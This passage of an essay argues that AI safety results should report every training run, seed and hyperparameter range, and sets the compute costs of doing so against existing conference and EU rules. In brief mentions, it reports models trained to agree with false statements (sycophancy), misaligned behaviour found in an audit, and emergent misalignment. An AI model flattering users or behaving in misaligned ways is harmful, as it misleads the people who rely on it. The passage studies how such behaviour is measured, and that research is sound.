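The range test needs several seeds per setting. The scores in the table have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Even if the new method were 4 points better on average at every setting, it would score lower in about a quarter of single-run comparisons. With five seeds per method, its mean score would be lower at about one setting in 20. The researchers therefore add two more seeds to each setting of their small-model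 sweep.

The new method has the lower average at 14 of the 20 settings, which gives a 95 percent interval of 46 to 88 percent for the share of settings where it helps. The other six are the only settings with learning rates above $3 \times 10^{-6}$. At the worst of them, the small model agrees with 41 percent of false statements under the new method and 22 percent under the old. The worst of 20 averages probably looks worse than it is, so the researchers retrain the full-sized model at that setting with five fresh seeds per method. It agrees with 38 percent of false statements under the new method and 21 percent under the old.

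Their conclusion now includes a warning that the method helps somewhat at low learning rates and can make the problem much worse at high ones. Anyone who adopted it because of the original announcement and used a high learning rate would have ended up with a more flattering assistant.

### What repeated training costs

The cost of a sweep is the number of settings times the number of seeds times the price of a run, which varies widely. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark of games and puzzles, reports that training a PPO agent on one task takes about 4 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Two hundred such runs would take 800 GPU-hours, or $2,400 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Cost is therefore a weak reason to run only three seeds in a small simulated environment.

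Language models take more compute. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 GPU-hours for each reinforcement-learning run of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, or two and a half to three days on four H200 chips. The table uses the midpoint, 264 GPU-hours, for the small model. For a large model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Khatri and colleagues report 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. The chips differ, so the table's columns are only roughly comparable.

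| Design | Runs | Small model, GPU-hours | Large model, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One setting, ten seeds | 10 | 2,640 | 1 million |
| 20 settings, one seed | 20 | 5,280 | 2 million |
| 20 settings, five seeds, two methods | 200 | 52,800 | 20 million |
| The price duopoly's learning-rate grid, 169 pairs with ten seeds | 1,690 | 446,160 | 169 million |

At $3 per GPU-hour, ten seeds cost about $8,000 for the small model and $3 million for the large one. Even for the small model, the full grid would cost $1.3 million and use about as many GPU-hours as the entire study by Khatri and colleagues.

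The invented study is much cheaper than that. If compute per run is proportional to the number of parameters, each run of the 1-billion-parameter model takes about 38 GPU-hours. The tuned comparison then takes 9,840 GPU-hours and the range test another 5,680, for a total of about 47,000 dollars. The basic record adds no cost, because the researchers had already paid for those 13 runs.

For a large model, nearly all the money goes on the fresh runs at full size. A 200-run sweep on the small model followed by ten runs of the large one would take 1.05 million GPU-hours, and the ten large runs would account for 95 percent of them. A company on a limited budget should therefore cut large runs before it cuts the sweep.

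These sums seem more manageable next to the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 3.75 percent as much computation as its pretraining, so nine more runs would have taken about a third as much as pretraining. Reinforcement learning's share has probably grown since then. Khatri and colleagues report that computation for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

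Published compute figures can also leave out the search. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for the reinforcement-learning run behind its released model, out of roughly 53,000 for all recorded stages. The list explicitly excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations (runs that remove one component to see what it contributes). Readers therefore can't tell how many attempts came before the successful run.

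### Cheaper designs

Random search is the easiest way to save compute. A grid with five values for each of four hyperparameters has 625 settings, while 60 random settings take about a tenth of the compute and try 60 different values of each hyperparameter instead of five. However, if a method fails in 1 percent of the range, 60 random settings have a 55 percent chance of missing that region. Random settings also tend to differ in every hyperparameter, so finding the cause of a failure usually takes further runs.

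Varying one hyperparameter at a time from a single starting point makes it easier to see what caused a change in results, and it needs only 17 settings for the same four hyperparameters. Similarly, Khatri and colleagues combined eight design choices into one recipe, then tested the recipe with each choice removed in turn, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Running the full recipe and the eight variants takes 144,000 GPU-hours, whereas testing every combination of the eight choices would take about 4.1 million.

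This design can't detect choices that substitute for each other. Suppose either of two components is enough to prevent training from collapsing. Removing only one changes nothing, so an experimenter might conclude that both are unnecessary, but removing both would make training collapse.

Researchers can also save compute by training one run part of the way, copying the checkpoint, and continuing each copy with a different seed or setting. Ten branches from the halfway point use as much compute as five and a half full runs. But all ten share whatever happened in the first half, which is when chance matters most for a rare behaviour. If a harmful habit develops during the first half in 20 percent of runs, ten branches from one checkpoint have an 80 percent chance of all being free of it, compared with 11 percent for ten separate runs. Branching is suitable for studying the later part of training,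 but researchers should count the ten branches as one run for anything that happens earlier.

Researchers can also stop runs early and extrapolate. Khatri and colleagues fitted their performance curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of their 16,000-hour runs and predicted the rest. For their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. This could halve the compute needed for a sweep. However, they tested it on the average success rate in mathematics, which rises smoothly when a recipe is stable. Extrapolation can't predict a late collapse or a harmful behaviour that hasn't appeared by the time the run is stopped.

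### What existing rules ask for

Machine-learning conferences already ask authors to report much of the basic information. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* includes "The range of hyper-parameters considered", the selection method and "The exact number of training and evaluation runs". ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, for a 2021 language-technology conference, has almost the same items and adds "The bounds for each hyperparameter" and the criterion for choosing among values.

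NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist. It asks whether they specified training details such as "hyperparameters, how they were chosen". Authors should also state clearly the "factors of variability that the error bars are capturing", such as initialization or the overall run. An author who follows this guidance can't present variation between test questions as variation between training runs. Authors should also disclose whether the project used more computing resources than the paper reports, for example on "preliminary or failed experiments that didn't make it into the paper". Readers then learn that failed experiments took place, but not how they turned out.

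NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist, but authors may answer "no" to its questions. NeurIPS gives "error bars are not reported because it would be too computationally expensive" as an example of a proper justification. Its guidance for reviewers of evaluation and dataset papers says that "no" answers are "typically not grounds for rejection". Authors therefore have to say what they did, but they can still publish a result from one run.

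The European Union's rules for the most advanced models concentrate on testing. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published by the European Commission, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They commit, under the safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), to evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

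The chapter's examples of how to show internal validity include "large enough sample sizes" and "re-running model evaluations multiple times under different conditions and in different environments". A company can do both with one trained model. Reproducibility means "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results", so it covers repeating the test but not the training.

Variation between training runs could still matter under the Code. A company may skip independent external evaluation of a model if it can show that the model is as safe as an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough for uncertainty, and the chapter gives measurement error and missing information about the earlier model as examples. A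 company that retrains a model with nearly the same recipe can't judge how wide that margin should be without some idea of how much scores vary between runs.

System cards, the documents in which companies describe their tests of a new model, follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95 percent confidence intervals for some tests, but its section on training doesn't report hyperparameters, seeds or the number of runs. OpenAI warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", but "settings" here means the situations in which people use the model, not choices made before training.

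Most of OpenAI's claims are about Astra itself, and the tests are the right evidence for them. One claim is also about the training. OpenAI reports that Astra usually refuses adversarial requests, "which we believe reflects the effectiveness of our robustness training". To check that the result generalizes, OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. This shows that Astra resists unfamiliar attacks, but to show the effect of the training, OpenAI would need to compare models trained with and without it, ideally over several runs.

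Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It states that "Unless otherwise specified, evaluations in this system card are from the final snapshots", and its description of training omits hyperparameters and run counts. In an automated audit, Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Opus 5, and less than in Mythos 5. This comparison is useful to someone choosing between the three models, but it can't show whether changes in training caused the differences or whether another seed would have reversed them.

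### The case against a requirement

Cost is the most obvious objection. Khatri and colleagues already complain that dependence on large-scale experiments sidelines most academic researchers. Requiring ten full-sized runs for every safety result would make this worse, and would stop some people from reporting valid findings based on a single run.

Running the sweep on a small model takes less compute but may give the wrong answer. In Schreiber and Goldstein's emergent-misalignment experiments, only the largest models were consistently affected, so a sweep on a small model would have been falsely reassuring. New runs at full size can show whether the results differ at the chosen setting, but not at the settings that researchers tried only on the small model.

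Researchers could also choose a range that makes their method look better. If the researchers in the invented example had set the upper limit for the learning rate at $3 \times 10^{-6}$, they could have reported success at 14 settings out of 14. That number would be correct, but readers would not learn about the failures at higher learning rates. A reporting requirement would have to cover the choice of range, and one that suits every method is hard to write. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that the field has no agreed standard for describing sensitivity.

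Companies have reason to keep their settings secret, since a competitor could save a lot of money by copying a good training recipe. The Code lets companies edit their public summaries "to protect sensitive commercial information".

Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, attacks the NeurIPS guidance on error bars on more basic grounds. Recht describes statistics as "a bunch of arbitrary rules we use for approval" and says nobody has explained why such rules would make machine-learning papers better. The criticism is fair when authors add error bars only to satisfy a reviewer, but it is weaker against a list of every run, which requires no statistical theory and lets readers judge for themselves. Recht also accepts statistical tests for approving medicines, and a safety result that helps a company decide whether to release a model is more like a drug trial than an ordinary conference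 paper.

### The case for a requirement

Without a rule, researchers who report everything are at a disadvantage. In the invented example, the candid team reports a 4-point improvement and a warning, while a team that reports only its best run shows a 15-point improvement. Readers can't tell that both teams ran the same experiment, and journals, customers and regulators will tend to favour the larger number. A requirement that applies to everyone removes the reward for leaving runs out.

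Replication depends on the same information. The SAC paper, for example, left out an exploration step that Patterson and colleagues needed to match its average. If a paper reports a safety result at one setting without explaining the choice, someone who fails to reproduce it can't tell whether the original finding was luck, whether it holds only in a narrow range of settings, or whether they made a mistake themselves.

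Some decisions also depend on how often training goes wrong. A company that plans to reuse a training recipe needs to know whether it produces a flawed model once in five runs or once in 50. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on OpenAI's card, claims that a successor to Astra already exists and that training it takes little more than a week. At that pace, evidence about the recipe could stay useful for longer than evidence about one set of weights, which would soon be out of date.

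These arguments support requiring different reporting for different claims. Anyone who publishes a safety result can provide the basic record, because they already have the information. Researchers should have to include the tuned comparison to claim that one method is better than another, and the range test to claim that a method works generally or that training does not produce a behaviour. Those who can't do the extra runs could still publish, as they can at NeurIPS, but they would have to limit their claims to what their existing runs showed. A single striking run could still be published as evidence that something can happen.

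Companies that need to keep their settings secret can still record them and limit who sees the record. Under the Code, the EU's AI Office can already request detailed descriptions of evaluations that the public sees only in summary, and it could receive run counts and settings in the same way. Companies could also publish relative values, such as "learning rates from a third to three times our default", which would show how wide a range they tested without revealing the actual values.

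It is harder to prevent researchers from choosing ranges that make their results look good. In the invented study, requiring the range to extend to the point of failure would have exposed the problem at high learning rates. But no rule about ranges stops someone from running a private sweep and then registering the range that worked, so the reported number of runs has to include private ones. Outsiders can't verify that number from a paper, but an auditor with access to a company's computing logs could.
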